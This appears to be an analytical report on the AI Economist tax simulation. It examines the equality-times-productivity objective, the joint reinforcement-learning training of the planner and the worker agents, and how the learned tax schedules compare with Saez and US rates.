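The two bottom rows are a hard case for the product. In one economy, an agent has nothing and the other three have 50 coins each, while in the other everyone has 25. Both have a product of 100, or 25 per agent. If the three better-off agents had 51 coins each, their economy would score higher than the equal one. Many people would say that no such gain could make up for leaving someone with nothing, and Rawls's rule would rank the equal economy higher however much the other three had.

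The product is not unusual in giving little weight to the penniless agent's poverty. Sen's function and Atkinson's with a = 0.5 both score the economy with the penniless agent above the one with equal shares. So does a plain sum of the simulated agents' utilities before subtracting labour, at 74 against 57. Atkinson's function scores the two economies equally when a is about 0.41 and favours equal shares when a is lower. Inverse-income-weighted welfare, the researchers' other objective, also favours equal shares. As the poorest agent's holding approaches zero, its weight approaches 1 and welfare before subtracting labour falls to about −1.3, compared with 14.2 when everyone has 25 coins.

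### Objections to ranking by position

The example shows a general weakness of rank weights, which is that they do not depend on how poor the poorest agent is. A coin for the poorest of four agents adds 2 to the product whether that agent has nothing or 10,000 coins. Moving a coin from one agent to the next poorer one always adds 2/3, whether the gap between them is 110 coins or 10. Atkinson's function increases more when the gap is wide, because the value it assigns to a coin depends on how many its owner already has.

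Rank weights can be defended as needing less information than Atkinson's function, but this advantage is smaller than it looks. They require only an ordering from poorest to richest, whereas Atkinson's function requires a judgement about how fast the value of money declines as income rises. But making the steps between ranks equal is also a judgement, since the generalised Ginis allow other steps.

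Rank weights also make the choice between two outcomes depend on people whom it does not affect. Suppose a policy could leave two agents with either 20 and 60 coins or 30 and 40. If the other two agents have 10 coins each, the product is higher for the second option (53.3 against 46.7). If they have 100 coins each, it is higher for the first (186.7 against 180). The other two agents' coins matter only because they determine the ranks, and so the weights, of the two agents whom the policy affects.

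With Atkinson's function, the bystanders make no difference. *Inequality and Welfare*, a study of the axioms behind such measures, notes that Atkinson's index is the only relative index with a certain kind of consistency between a population and its subgroups. Defenders of rank weights can answer that inequality is a relation between people, so the value of a gain should depend on who else is above and below. This is convincing if one accepts Sen's idea that falling behind is itself a harm, but less convincing for agents whose utility does not depend on anyone else's coins.

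Stark and Budzinski respond to two further criticisms of relative deprivation. The first is that people care about rank itself, whereas relative deprivation seems to measure only gaps in money. They show that it already includes rank, because a person's deprivation equals the share of people who are richer multiplied by the average gap to them. The second is that a coin gained by someone far ahead counts the same as one gained by someone just ahead, although people may resent these gains differently. They propose a broader class of deprivation measures with an extra parameter. This fixes the problem, but the weights are no longer simple and the designer has another number to choose.

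### Work without a cost

The rank weights apply only to coins, so the product does not depend on how much labour the agents did to earn them. Suppose four agents have 100 coins each, which give each agent 43.7 units of utility before subtracting labour. Each agent's utility is 23.7 if it has done 20 units of labour and 3.7 if it has done 40, but the product is 400 in both cases.

The product can even be higher for an outcome that every agent would reject. If the agents each do 20 units of labour and end up with 100 coins, their utility is 23.7. If they each do 40 units and end up with 110 coins, their utility falls to 7.2, but the product rises from 400 to 440.

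The equality index also leaves out differences in effort. Leaving materials aside, the most skilled agent in the 2020 economy earns 222 coins from ten houses with 21 units of labour. The least skilled agent needs about 41 units, nearly twice as many, to earn the same amount. If both end up with 222 coins, they count as perfectly equal in the index.

The planner cannot order agents to work, and they turn down jobs that are not worth the effort. This limits the harm from ignoring effort but does not remove it, because taxes and equal shares affect how much agents choose to work. If a larger equal share leads the poorest agent to gather less wood, the product counts the coins the agent no longer earns, at a weight of 2 each, but not the value of the extra rest. If a tax cut leads an agent to work more, the product counts the extra pay in full, even though pay for the last bit of work only just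 covers the effort. A planner that maximises the product therefore has more reason to encourage work by poorer agents than one that maximises their utility. The product gives no weight to the richest agent's effort or the coins it keeps.

Sen proposed his function for comparing national incomes, where leaving out leisure is less strange than in a problem where the burden of work is the main obstacle to redistribution. A designer might leave leisure out because effort is hard to observe, or because they want the planner to raise material living standards and let the agents look after their own leisure.

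## How the planner and the workers learn together

The rank weights show which agents' coins the planner should try to increase, but the planner can only set tax rates. The agents know those rates when they choose how much to work, so the planner has to judge each tax schedule by what the agents will earn under it. It has to learn to do this while the agents are still learning how to earn coins.

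### One maximisation inside another

The simplest case is a flat tax, where a government taxes all income at one rate and shares out the revenue equally. Suppose a group of agents earns 200 coins without taxes, with an equality index of 0.4 and an income elasticity of 0.4. This elasticity means that agents earn about 0.4 per cent less when the share of income they keep falls by 1 per cent.

| Tax rate | Equality | Total coins | Product | Product if incomes stayed the same |
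|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 | 200 | 80 | 80 |
| 25% | 0.55 | 178 | 98 | 110 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 152 | 106 | 140 |
| 75% | 0.85 | 115 | 98 | 170 |
| 95% | 0.97 | 60 | 59 | 194 |

A planner that took incomes as fixed would raise the tax rate to 100 per cent. When the agents respond to the tax, equality times productivity is 200 × k^0.4 × (1 − 0.6k), where k is the share of income they keep, and the best rate is about 52 per cent.

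The planner in Gather-Trade-Build faces the same problem with seven rates instead of one. It must find the rates that maximise equality times productivity, given that every agent maximises its own utility under those rates. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first, anticipating how followers will respond once they see the move. The 2020 version of *The AI Economist* makes the comparison in a footnote. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses the more exact term "reverse Stackelberg game", because a tax-setter announces a rule that links each follower's payment to what that follower does.

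The workers also affect one another, through market prices and by blocking each other's paths, so their response to a tax schedule is the outcome of a second game among themselves. The natural solution to this game is a Nash equilibrium, in which no worker can do better by changing only its own behaviour.

The researchers trained the planner and the agents at the same time. They called the agents' learning the inner loop and the planner's the outer loop, but neither loop has to finish before the other can continue. Solving the nested problem directly would mean training the agents under each of the 1.8 billion possible schedules until they stopped improving, and recording the product of equality and productivity each time. At 50 million steps per schedule, this would take 90 million times as many steps as the longest training run in the project.

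Simultaneous learning is unstable because each side keeps changing the problem the other is solving. Suppose the planner raises the rate on high incomes. At first the most skilled agent builds as many houses as before, so revenue and the product of equality and productivity both rise, and the planner learns to set still higher rates. The agent then learns that its last few houses are no longer worth building. It builds less, the agents who sold it materials lose income, and the product falls. By the time the planner has learned to lower the rate, the agent has settled into working less. Both sides also try actions at random, which makes the other's experience noisier. In the 2022 version of *The AI Economist*, the planner's reward swings widely early in training, even with every stabilising measure in place.

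### One round of training

The 2021 version of *The AI Economist* repeats the following round until training ends:

1. Thirty copies of the simulation run in parallel for 200 steps, or two tax years.
2. At each step, every agent picks one of 50 actions: four moves, 44 buy or sell orders, building a house, or doing nothing.
3. On the first step of a tax year, the planner sets the seven rates. On the other 99 steps it only observes.
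4. On the last step of the tax year, the simulation collects the tax and shares it out.
5. The program records each observation, action and reward, for the agents and for the planner.
6. After 200 steps, the program uses these records to adjust both neural networks, then discards them.

The planner observes how much wood, stone and money each agent holds and each agent's income in the previous year. It also observes the open bids and asking prices in the market, recent trading prices and volumes, and the current tax rates. It cannot observe skill, but its network carries information from one step to the next, so it could in principle infer from incomes which agents are skilled builders. The researchers removed the map from the planner's observations after 2020 because pilot experiments showed no effect on performance.

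The agents also observe the current tax rates, the marginal rate on their next coin, and an anonymous list of last year's incomes. They can therefore learn to behave differently under different taxes, and the planner's experiments are informative only if they do.

In the four-agent economy of 2021, each round produced 24,000 records for the agents and 6,000 for the planner. The program then updated the agents' network 40 times and the planner's four times, with a smaller step size for the planner. The agents could therefore adapt much faster than the tax rates changed. This brings joint training closer to the nested problem, where the agents respond fully before the planner moves, although the researchers do not give that as their reason for these settings.

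Training with taxes in 2021 ran for a billion steps, or a million episodes, which covered ten million tax years. In that time, the four agents chose four billion actions between them, while the planner set rates only ten million times.

### What the planner receives as a reward

The next table shows the planner's reward at each step as four agents begin an episode. The reward is the change in equality times productivity. One agent has gathered wood and stone and builds the first house.

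| Event | Coins held | Product | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | |
| An agent builds a house for 22 coins | 0, 0, 0, 22 | 0 | 0 |
| It buys wood for 4 coins | 0, 0, 4, 18 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| It buys stone from another agent for 4 coins | 0, 4, 4, 14 | 8 | 5.33 |
| Each agent pays 30% tax and gets an equal share back | 1.65, 4.45, 4.45, 11.45 | 12.2 | 4.2 |

The rewards add up to 12.2, the final product. This holds for an episode of any length, because every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

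(P₁ − P₀) + (P₂ − P₁) + … + (P_H − P_(H−1)) = P_H − P₀

Here P_t is the product after step t, H is the number of steps, and P₀ is zero.

Only about a third of the total reward in the example arrives when the agents pay tax. The rest comes from trades that might have happened under any tax rates. The planner must compare many episodes to separate the effect of its choices from everything else.

The rewards add up to the final product only if later rewards count as much as earlier ones. With the discount factor of 0.998 used in training, the sum of rewards over 1,000 steps can be rearranged as:

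0.998^1000 × P_H + 0.002 × Σ 0.998^t × P_t, summed over steps 1 to 999

The first coefficient is 0.135, so the planner's stated objective is close to a weighted average of equality times productivity over the whole episode. The final value has a weight of about 13.5 per cent, and early years weigh more than late ones. This objective favours a tax policy that equalises holdings early over one that reaches the same final product later. The researchers, however, judged policies by their results at the end of the episode.

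### How the networks improve

The agents learn faster because they share one network. With four agents, the network gets four times as much experience, and a useful behaviour that one agent discovers becomes available to the others. Each agent still has its own memory of the episode. But an adjustment that helps the builder may also change what the gatherers do, so the agents learn less independently than separate people would.

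Both networks learn by proximal policy optimisation, or PPO. A second output of the learning program, the value function, forecasts the total future reward from each situation. If an action leads to more reward than the forecast, its advantage A is positive and the program makes the action more probable. If it leads to less, A is negative and the action becomes less probable. Because A is a noisy estimate, one lucky outcome could change the policy too much. PPO limits this by maximising the average of:

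min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

Here r is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose the planner sets a rate of 30 per cent with probability 0.10 and gets a better result than forecast. If ε is 0.2, a common choice, raising that probability above 0.12 brings no further gain until the program has collected new data. The limit also lets the program safely reuse the same records for several adjustments.

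### Four ways to stabilise training

PPO limits the size of each adjustment, but the planner and the agents can still learn the wrong lessons from each other. The researchers added four measures to counter this.

The 2020 version of *The AI Economist* first trains the agents without taxes for 50 million steps. Untrained agents have to learn that they can earn coins by building houses from wood and stone. If tax rates changed at random during that time, the same house would earn them a lot after tax in one year and almost nothing in the next, and they could easily learn not to build. The 2021 version also gives 50 million steps in its text, but 25 million in its table of settings.

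Even without taxes, the utility penalty for labour can discourage an untrained agent from working. A hundred moves at 0.21 each lower its utility by 21 units, and it needs about 40 coins to make up for that. An agent that moves at random is unlikely to earn that much, so it learns to do nothing and never finds out how to earn more. To prevent this, the 2021 version phases in the penalty during the tax-free stage, so that agents learn how to earn money before they learn whether it is worth the effort.

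The third measure is a cap on tax rates when taxes begin. An untrained planner picks rates more or less at random, so they average near 50 per cent and are often close to 100. Agents trained without taxes would suddenly lose much of their pay and might stop working. The researchers therefore capped every rate at 10 per cent at first and raised the cap steadily to 100 per cent, over 54 million steps in 2020 and 27 million in 2021.

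The last measure forces the planner to keep its choices varied. The researchers added a bonus to its objective for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its choices are:

Entropy = −Σ p log p

The sum is over the available choices, and p is the probability of each. Entropy is zero if the planner always makes the same choice and highest if all choices are equally likely. In 2021 the bonus started strong enough to make taxes nearly random, then declined over the first 50 million steps with taxes.

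Without this period of random taxes, the planner might settle on rates of around 30 per cent before the agents had trained under any others. If it then tried 60 per cent, the agents would probably keep working as before, because they had not learned how to respond to that rate. Redistribution would rise with no loss of output, and the planner would wrongly learn that high taxes do no harm. Agents that have already trained under a wide range of rates respond more realistically straight away.

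A smaller entropy bonus applies to both the planner and the agents for the rest of training. It keeps them exploring, but it also means the trained planner gives up a little of the product of equality and productivity for more varied actions.

Yang and colleagues object that these measures are hard to tune and don't fix the underlying problem. They argue that adding a planner that learns in the same way as the agents enlarges the multi-agent system without addressing the nested problem. Their own planner calculates how a small change in tax rates would alter the agents' next learning step, and how the altered behaviour would affect social welfare. It then checks this effect on new data from the updated agents.

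The two approaches were compared in *Escape Room*, a small game with a known optimum. An agent earns 10 points for leaving through a door, but only if enough other agents each give up a point to pull a lever. The planner can reward agents for pulling it. A planner with standard reinforcement learning had serious difficulty even in small games of this type, whereas one that anticipated how the agents would learn could reach the optimum. This is good evidence that joint learning can fail on easy problems. However, the second method requires access to the agents' learning rule, which no real tax authority has, and it still anticipates only a short stretch of their learning.

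### A test with a known answer

Nobody knows the best tax schedule for Gather-Trade-Build, but Saez's formula provides one for the one-step economy of 100 agents. In the 2021 version of *The AI Economist*, an agent's income in that economy is its hours of work multiplied by its hourly wage, which ranges from 1.24 to 159.1. Its utility is:

u = income after tax and equal share − 0.0005 × hours^3.5

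Ignoring the hundredth of its own tax that it gets back, an agent with a wage of 20 does best to work about 42 hours without taxes and about 32 hours at a marginal rate of 50 per cent. The formula implies an elasticity of 0.4 at every wage, the same as in the flat-tax example. No agent's best choice depends on what the others do.

The planner learned rates very close to those from Saez's formula, and the difference in social welfare was not statistically significant. Both did much better than no taxes or the US rates. The experiment used only five random seeds, too few to rule out a small difference in welfare, but the two schedules are convincingly similar. The researchers also tried a range of elasticities for the Saez tax and kept the best one, which made it a strong benchmark.

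However, the planner in this test maximised utilitarian welfare in the later sense, which weights each person's utility by the inverse of their income, not equality times productivity. With equal weights, the best policy would have been no tax, because utility in the one-step economy rises in proportion to money. Equality times productivity has a different optimum, because it depends on how people rank by income and doesn't include the value of rest.

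The test therefore supports the learning method, but it did not use the objective behind the 2020 headline result. The researchers could have tested that objective too, because each agent's best response follows from a formula. A computer could search directly for the tax schedule with the highest product of equality and productivity, and the researchers could compare it with what the planner learns. The one-step economy also leaves out most of what makes joint learning difficult in Gather-Trade-Build, such as trade, competition for materials, and earning more in one tax year and less in the next.

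### What training does not guarantee

The researchers report that the 400 million steps used in 2020 were enough for the policies to become stable, meaning that this learning process had stopped changing them. Stability is a weaker condition than equilibrium, because an agent might still do better with a strategy it has never tried. The researchers described computing equilibria for such an environment as "out-of-reach".

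Existing theory does not guarantee that the planner and the workers will settle on stable policies. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes that reinforcement learning has no global convergence guarantees outside tabular settings, where the program stores a separate value for every situation and action. Gather-Trade-Build has too many situations to list in a table, so it uses neural networks instead. Even in the tabular case, learning in leader-follower games can fail to settle. *Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Value Iteration for General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2026) finds that a standard learning rule reaches a fixed point under suitable conditions, but that in some games the two players' policies cycle. In a tax system, high rates could lead to less work, then lower rates, more work and high rates again.

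Even if the agents reach an equilibrium, it may not be the only one. The review *Deep mechanism design* points out that when people share a resource that replenishes itself, there are often several equilibria, some good for everyone and others bad. Wood and stone in Gather-Trade-Build are resources of this kind. The same tax rates could therefore lead to different values of equality times productivity, depending on which equilibrium the agents reached. Rawat describes later work by Curry and colleagues (2022), who trained 100 consumers, 10 firms and a government together. In a version of that economy with foreign trade, they found several approximate equilibria that differed in kind. Without a staged curriculum, their agents learned only trivial behaviour.

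The planner may not have found the best rates even when the agents have reached an equilibrium. It improves its tax schedule by small adjustments, so it can stop at one that beats all similar schedules even though a very different one would do better. *LLM Economist* (2025), which uses language models as workers and tax-setter, describes the search as climbing a "rugged" landscape, where it is easy to end up on a minor peak. This doesn't invalidate a finding that one schedule scored higher than another in the simulation, but nobody has shown that the learned schedule is optimal.

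Later methods have guarantees, but under assumptions that Gather-Trade-Build may not meet. In *No-Regret Learning in Stackelberg Games with an Application to Electric Ride-Hailing*, Maddux, Maljkovic and colleagues (2025) prove that a leader can approach a Stackelberg equilibrium without knowing what its followers want. Their leader sets charging prices for ride-hailing companies and observes only the cost of the result. The proof assumes that this cost varies smoothly with the prices and that the followers come close to a Nash equilibrium every time, but agents that are still learning may not do so.

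*Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) analyses convergence for followers whose situations develop independently, which excludes agents who trade and compete for the same wood. It also assumes that followers who are indifferent between several responses choose the one the leader prefers. This matters for taxes because an agent whose pay for one more house only just covers the effort is indifferent about building it.

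The most relevant evidence from a large simulated economy comes from a method by Mi and colleagues (2025), which Rawat also describes. It follows the nested problem more closely by training the households and the government in turn. It holds the tax policy fixed while up to 1,000 households learn a nearly optimal response, then holds the households fixed while the government improves its policy. Each household responds to the population as a whole instead of to every other household separately. This shortcut suits an economy in which no single household has much effect on the others, but it would work poorly in a group of four.

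Mi and colleagues also measured exploitability, which is how much a participant could gain by switching to a better strategy while the others kept theirs. It fell steadily during training, which suggests that the participants were approaching an equilibrium. Researchers could run the same check in Gather-Trade-Build by freezing the planner and three of the agents, training the fourth from scratch, and measuring how much its utility rises. A large gain would show that the agents had not fully adapted to the taxes. A small gain would suggest that they had, but would not prove it, because the retrained agent could also miss a better strategy.

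## How the learned taxes compared with standard tax rules

The researchers compared the planner in Gather-Trade-Build with three existing rules: no tax, the 2018 US federal rates, and rates from Saez's formula. The planner had the highest product of equality and productivity in every experiment, although one of its leads was not statistically significant. Its lead over the Saez tax is harder to interpret because the researchers did not derive the Saez rates from that product.

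### The three baselines

The first baseline, which the papers call the free market, sets all seven rates to zero, so there is no revenue to share out. The second applies the US rates in every tax year. The third, the Saez tax, recalculates its rates from agents' recent incomes. The US and Saez taxes use the same brackets as the planner and pay the revenue back in equal shares. The researchers trained agents separately under each rule, so the agents had time to adapt to the rates they faced.

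Of the standard rules, only the Saez tax is meant to be optimal. The US rates are a familiar reference point, but the real system has deductions and credits, and its revenue pays for public services instead of equal cash payments. Outscoring the US rates in this simulation is therefore not evidence that the US could improve its tax system in the same way.

In 2020 the researchers also tried a simpler planner that set taxes as a weighted sum of its observations. It did much worse than the US rates, the Saez tax and the neural network, and they left it out of the results.

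### How the Saez formula sets a rate

Saez's formula gives the best marginal rate at an income of z:

τ(z) = (1 − G(z)) / (1 − G(z) + a(z) × e(z))

- **G(z)** is the average welfare weight of the people who earn more than z. A person's weight is the value of giving them one more coin, scaled so that the average over the whole population is 1.
- **a(z)**, the local Pareto parameter, is z × f(z) / (1 − F(z)). F(z) is the share of people who earn less than z, and f(z) is the share who earn within one coin of it. The parameter is high when many people earn about z and few earn more.
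- **e(z)** is the elasticity of income at z.

Suppose 1,000 people form five equal groups that earn around 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 coins. Then 600 people earn less than 60 coins and 400 earn more. Suppose also that 5 people earn between 60 and 61 coins. If weights are proportional to one divided by income, the 400 higher earners have an average weight of 0.24. The local Pareto parameter is 60 × 5 / 400, or 0.75. With an elasticity of 1, the best rate at 60 coins is (1 − 0.24) / (1 − 0.24 + 0.75), or about 50 per cent.

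Raising the rate from 50 to 51 per cent on the single coin between 60 and 61 shows why. The 400 higher earners each pay 0.01 coins more, or 4 coins in total. Sharing out these coins adds 4 to welfare and taking them subtracts 4 × 0.24 = 0.96, for a net gain of 3.04. The 5 people in the band now keep 2 per cent less of their next coin, so each earns 1.2 coins less, or 6 in total. At a tax rate of about half, the government loses 3 coins in tax, which almost cancels the gain.

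The 5 people also lose the other 3 coins, which they would have taken home. Saez's formula leaves out this loss because they also work less, and at the margin the extra rest is worth about as much to them as the lost pay.

In the simulation, the researchers sorted recent incomes into narrow bins, calculated a rate for each bin and averaged the rates within each tax bracket. For the top bracket they used a = m / (m − 510), where m is the average income of agents earning more than 510 coins. If m is 1,020, a is 2, but if m is 680, a is 4 and the formula gives a much lower rate. Skill has an upper limit in Gather-Trade-Build, so very high incomes are rarer than in a Pareto distribution. As a result, the Saez rates mostly fall as income rises.

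### The scores in each version

The 2021 and 2022 versions of *The AI Economist* report the same experiments, so there are two sets of results.

| | 2020 | 2021–22 | 2021–22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Planner's lead over the Saez tax on the product | 16% | 12% | 8.6% |
| Random seeds | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Elasticity in the Saez tax | Regression | Search | Search |

The last two columns refer to the four-quadrant map. A random seed sets the chance events in a training run, so ten seeds mean ten separate runs.

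The 2020 planner scored about 31 per cent higher than no tax, with 47 per cent more equality and 11 per cent less productivity. The US rates and the Saez tax both produced less equality than the planner and a larger loss of productivity, so the planner would have beaten them under any score that rises with both measures. Only the comparison with no tax depends on the exponent applied to equality, and the planner scores higher if that exponent is above about 0.3.

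*Tax Relief the AI Way*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, gives scores of 1,664 for the planner, 1,435 for the Saez tax, 1,278 for no tax and 1,261 for the US rates. The planner's score is 16 per cent above the Saez tax and 30 per cent above no tax, which matches the 2020 experiments but not the results of the 2022 version, whose text does not include these figures. The article also mentions human players, who took part only in 2020.

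The scores come from a secondary source with at least one clear mistake, which is that it describes the trade-off between equality and productivity as one between productivity and the *quality* of houses. The scores are still plausible because their ratios closely match the published percentages. If they are right, the US rates did slightly worse than no tax.

Between the 16 per cent result and the 12 per cent result, the researchers changed the simulation and the training, and gave the Saez tax a better elasticity. Any of these changes could have affected the lead, so the fall does not mean that the planner got worse. Salesforce still quoted the 16 per cent when it announced the 2022 article, but correctly attributed it to the first release.

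### How reliable the differences are

The main text of *The AI Economist* (2020) reports the variation across ten seeds but describes no significance test for the experiments with simulated agents. In the later experiments, the researchers averaged each run's results over its last 3,000 episodes and compared the tax rules with a two-sample t-test. They used ten seeds for the four-quadrant map and five for each variant of Split-World, the map that water divides in two.

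The planner was compared with three baselines on two objectives in six scenarios, and its lead was statistically significant in 35 of the 36 comparisons. The exception was the comparison with the US rates on equality times productivity, in the Split-World variant where the two agents of middling skill start in the half with both materials. This does not show that the two were equally good, because a real but modest lead could easily go undetected with only five seeds.

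If the planner had no real advantage, about two of the 36 comparisons would be significant by chance at the 5 per cent level. The results are therefore very unlikely to be due to lucky training runs. The tests don't show, for example, whether the planner would still lead with different labour costs, skills or maps.

The planner's 8.6 per cent lead with ten agents was over the Saez tax. With ten agents, the US rates often had a higher product of equality and productivity than the Saez tax, and in those cases the planner's lead over the best baseline was smaller than its lead over the Saez tax.

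The planner beat the Saez tax on inverse-income-weighted welfare by 8 per cent with four agents and by 2 per cent with ten. These percentages are less meaningful than those for the product, and not comparable with them, because utility, unlike the product, has no natural zero. For example, a rise in welfare from 100 to 108 is a gain of 8 per cent, but adding 100 to every agent's utility would reduce the gain to about 4 per cent without changing anyone's situation.

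### The weights in the Saez tax

The researchers gave each income a weight inversely proportional to that income. The 2020 version of *The AI Economist* says that the resulting tax "does not explicitly optimize for the product" of equality and productivity, but that these weights tended to improve it in practice. The researchers trained the planner directly on this product, which they also used to compare the taxes.

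The Saez weights do not exactly match the other objective either. According to a footnote in the same paper, they are calculated as if an extra coin were equally useful to everyone, whereas the agents value coins less as they get richer. Allowing for this would raise the weight of an agent with 10 coins from 14 times to about 26 times that of an agent with 140 coins.

The Saez tax is also mismatched with the objectives because it treats each agent's income in each year as a separate data point, while both objectives depend on the coins an agent has accumulated. If a builder earns 20 coins in one year and 300 in the next, the first year counts as a poor person's income. This makes the population look more unequal than it is over a whole episode, and probably pushes the rates up.

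### The elasticity that worked best

In 2020 the researchers estimated the elasticity by regression from the 30,000 most recent pairs of incomes and tax rates. A well-known problem with this method is that an agent's marginal rate also depends on its income. If rates fall as income rises, high earners face low rates because they are high earners, and the regression can wrongly indicate a strong response to tax.

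In the later experiments, the researchers trained agents under a range of flat taxes and measured how total income varied with the share that agents kept. This gave an elasticity of about 0.87 in the four-agent economy. They then tried a range of elasticities in the Saez tax, with three seeds for each, and found that about 3 gave the best results on both objectives. They repeated this search for every scenario and objective, and used the best value each time when comparing the Saez tax with the planner.

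An elasticity of 3 is an implausible description of how the agents' total income responds to a flat tax. A 50 per cent flat tax would reduce total income by 45 per cent with an elasticity of 0.87 and by 88 per cent with an elasticity of 3. The higher value is better understood as a correction that lowers the Saez rates. In the example with 1,000 people, it reduces the rate at 60 coins from 54 to 25 per cent.

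The search made the comparison fairer, because it tuned the Saez tax to the same measure as the planner. But it could tune only one number. The formula can be rewritten as:

τ / (1 − τ) = (1 − G) / (a × e)

For a given income distribution, raising e from 0.87 to 3 divides the right-hand side by about 3.4 at every income, so all the rates fall together. The search therefore could not lower the rates on small incomes while raising those on large ones, even if that would have increased the product, whereas the planner could set all seven rates separately.

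### The rates that rank weights imply

A fairer Saez tax would use weights taken from the product of equality and productivity. The following derivation is original to this report and applies Saez's reasoning to the rank weights from the section on what the product rewards. It assumes a large population in which people do not trade, make a single decision about how much to work, and do not work less just because they have more money (no income effects).

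In a large population, a person's rank weight is twice the share of people who are richer, or 2(1 − F). The average weight of everyone above that person is 1 − F, so 1 − G is simply F. Putting this into Saez's formula gives:

τ = F / (F + a × e)

This rate would be right if the planner valued people's rest as well as their coins, but the product ignores rest. When a higher rate makes people at an income of z work less, the product counts their lost take-home pay in full, at a weight of 2(1 − F). Including this loss changes the condition to:

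τ / (1 − τ) = F / (a × e) − 2(1 − F)

In the example with 1,000 people, F is 0.6 at an income of 60 coins. With an elasticity of 1, the rate is 44 per cent if rest counts and exactly zero if it does not, compared with 50 per cent under the inverse-income weights. If rest does not count, introducing a small tax brings no net benefit, because it gains 2.4 from redistribution but the 5 people who respond lose 3 coins of pay in total, which is also worth 2.4 at a weight of 0.8.

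The next table compares the rates when incomes follow a Pareto distribution with a = 2 and the elasticity is 0.25. The planner cannot set negative rates, so negative values are set to zero.

| Share of people earning less | Inverse-income weights | Rank weights, rest counted | Rank weights, rest ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 29% | 0% |
| 50% | 37% | 50% | 0% |
| 80% | 53% | 62% | 55% |
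| 95% | 61% | 66% | 64% |
| 99% | 64% | 66% | 66% |

The last column matches the product of equality and productivity. It differs most from the inverse-income weights for the poorer half of the population, whose earnings count heavily in the product but whose leisure is not counted. All three columns are similar for the richest people, because each method gives them very little weight.

One check on the second formula is to add up its condition over all incomes, which gives the best flat tax:

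τ / (1 − τ) = Gini / e − (1 − Gini)

With a Gini index of 0.6 and an elasticity of 0.4, this gives 52 per cent, the same as the direct calculation in the previous section's flat-tax example. The economists Laurent Simula and Alain Trannoy have studied optimal taxes for objectives based on the Gini index. The formulas here are independent of their work and lack the authority of a published result.

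These rates are also not a prediction for Gather-Trade-Build, because its four agents are too few for a smooth ranking, each agent gets back part of the tax it pays, and rank depends on accumulated coins instead of yearly income.

### How much the mismatch could explain

The formulas can still give a rough idea of how much the Saez tax loses by using the wrong weights. Suppose an economy has no trade, its untaxed incomes follow a Pareto distribution with a = 1.5 (giving an initial equality of 0.5), and the true elasticity is 0.87. The schedule that maximises equality times productivity then scores about 13 per cent more than no tax, while a Saez tax with inverse-income weights and a tuned elasticity scores 7 to 9 per cent more. The first schedule therefore leads by 4 or 5 per cent even without trade. With a = 2 and an elasticity of 0.25, its lead is less than 2 per cent.

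These approximate figures for invented economies suggest that mismatched objectives could account for a few percentage points of the planner's 12 per cent lead, but probably not most of it.

The mismatch also doesn't explain why an assumed elasticity of 3 worked best. In the invented economy, where the true elasticity is 0.87, the Saez tax works best with an assumed elasticity above 0.87 but well below 3. In Gather-Trade-Build, about 3 was also best for weighted welfare. That objective gives poor agents even more weight than the Saez tax does, so it should, if anything, favour higher rates on the rich and a lower assumed elasticity.

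### The researchers' explanation: trade

The researchers attribute the Saez tax's weakness to trade between agents. Saez's analysis treats each person's response to tax as independent of everyone else's. In Gather-Trade-Build, a higher tax rate on income between 204 and 510 coins leads the most skilled agent to buy less wood and stone. Prices and sales fall, and so do the incomes of the two least skilled agents, who never earn enough to pay that rate. The 2021 version of *The AI Economist* says that the gap between the two elasticities is "in significant part" due to such interactions, and the 2022 version calls them "a key factor".

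This effect can be large when the objective is equality times productivity. In the earlier example of a house built by the most skilled agent, the payments for materials added about three times as much to the score as a 30 per cent tax on the rest of the income. If a higher rate stops the agent from building that house, Saez's formula includes the lost tax but not the lost sales of materials. A planner that learns from experience takes both into account.

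The evidence shows that trade matters, but not how much of the learned taxes' lead it explains. The flat-tax estimate of 0.87 comes from agents who were trading, so it already includes any effect of trade on total income under a flat tax. It does not capture how a tax on one bracket affects the incomes of agents in other brackets.

It also does not account for agents moving income from one year to another. They gain nothing by doing this under a flat tax, but they do gain under the falling rates of the Saez tax, as the next section describes. Taxable income may therefore respond more strongly to the Saez rates than to a flat tax, even without trade.

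The planner also has the advantage of observing what each agent owns and changing the rates from year to year within an episode, whereas the Saez tax relies on incomes pooled from many episodes. Some of the planner's lead may come from this flexibility. For the experiments with human players, the researchers took a single fixed schedule from one of their trained planners. They describe that schedule's results in the simulation only as "competitive" with those of the Saez tax.

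### An experiment that would separate the causes

The existing experiments do not separate these explanations. The planner matched Saez's formula in the one-step economy, but that economy had no trade, no timing and almost no mismatch in objectives, so the result does not identify which of the three differences matters in Gather-Trade-Build.

The easiest next step would be the test suggested in the previous section, training a planner on equality times productivity in that economy. Any lead the planner had over a tuned Saez tax with inverse-income weights would have to come from the objective. A Saez tax based on the second rank-weight formula should then remove most of that lead.

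In Gather-Trade-Build, researchers could vary the weights and trade separately:

| | Agents can trade | Agents cannot trade |
|---|---|---|
| Saez tax with inverse-income weights | The published comparison | Removes trade |
| Saez tax with rank weights, rest ignored | Removes the mismatch | Removes both |

Each cell would need its own planner and its own search for the best elasticity. If the planner's lead shrinks mainly when the weights change, the published comparison made tax theory look weaker than it is. If the lead shrinks mainly when trading stops, the researchers' explanation is right. The lead could also depend on both changes together, since poor agents' lost sales matter more when the objective gives their coins a high weight.

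Stopping trade would change the economy in other ways, because agents who now earn their income by selling materials would have to build houses themselves. A less drastic version would keep trade but fix the prices of wood and stone and let agents buy from and sell to an outside market in any amount. The most skilled agent could then buy less without reducing anyone else's sales.

Two more runs would show how much the planner gains from being able to change its tax schedule. In one, the planner would choose a single schedule and keep it for all ten years. In the other, a standard search program would look for the seven fixed rates that give the highest product of equality and productivity, retraining the agents for each set of rates. If this search matched the planner, most of the planner's lead over the Saez tax would come from setting seven rates freely to maximise that product, and a government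 would not need a neural network to achieve it.

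## What tax schedules the planner learned and how workers responded

In each version of the work, the planner's tax rates go up and down from one bracket to the next. The US rates, by contrast, rise with income, and the Saez rates in Gather-Trade-Build mostly fall.

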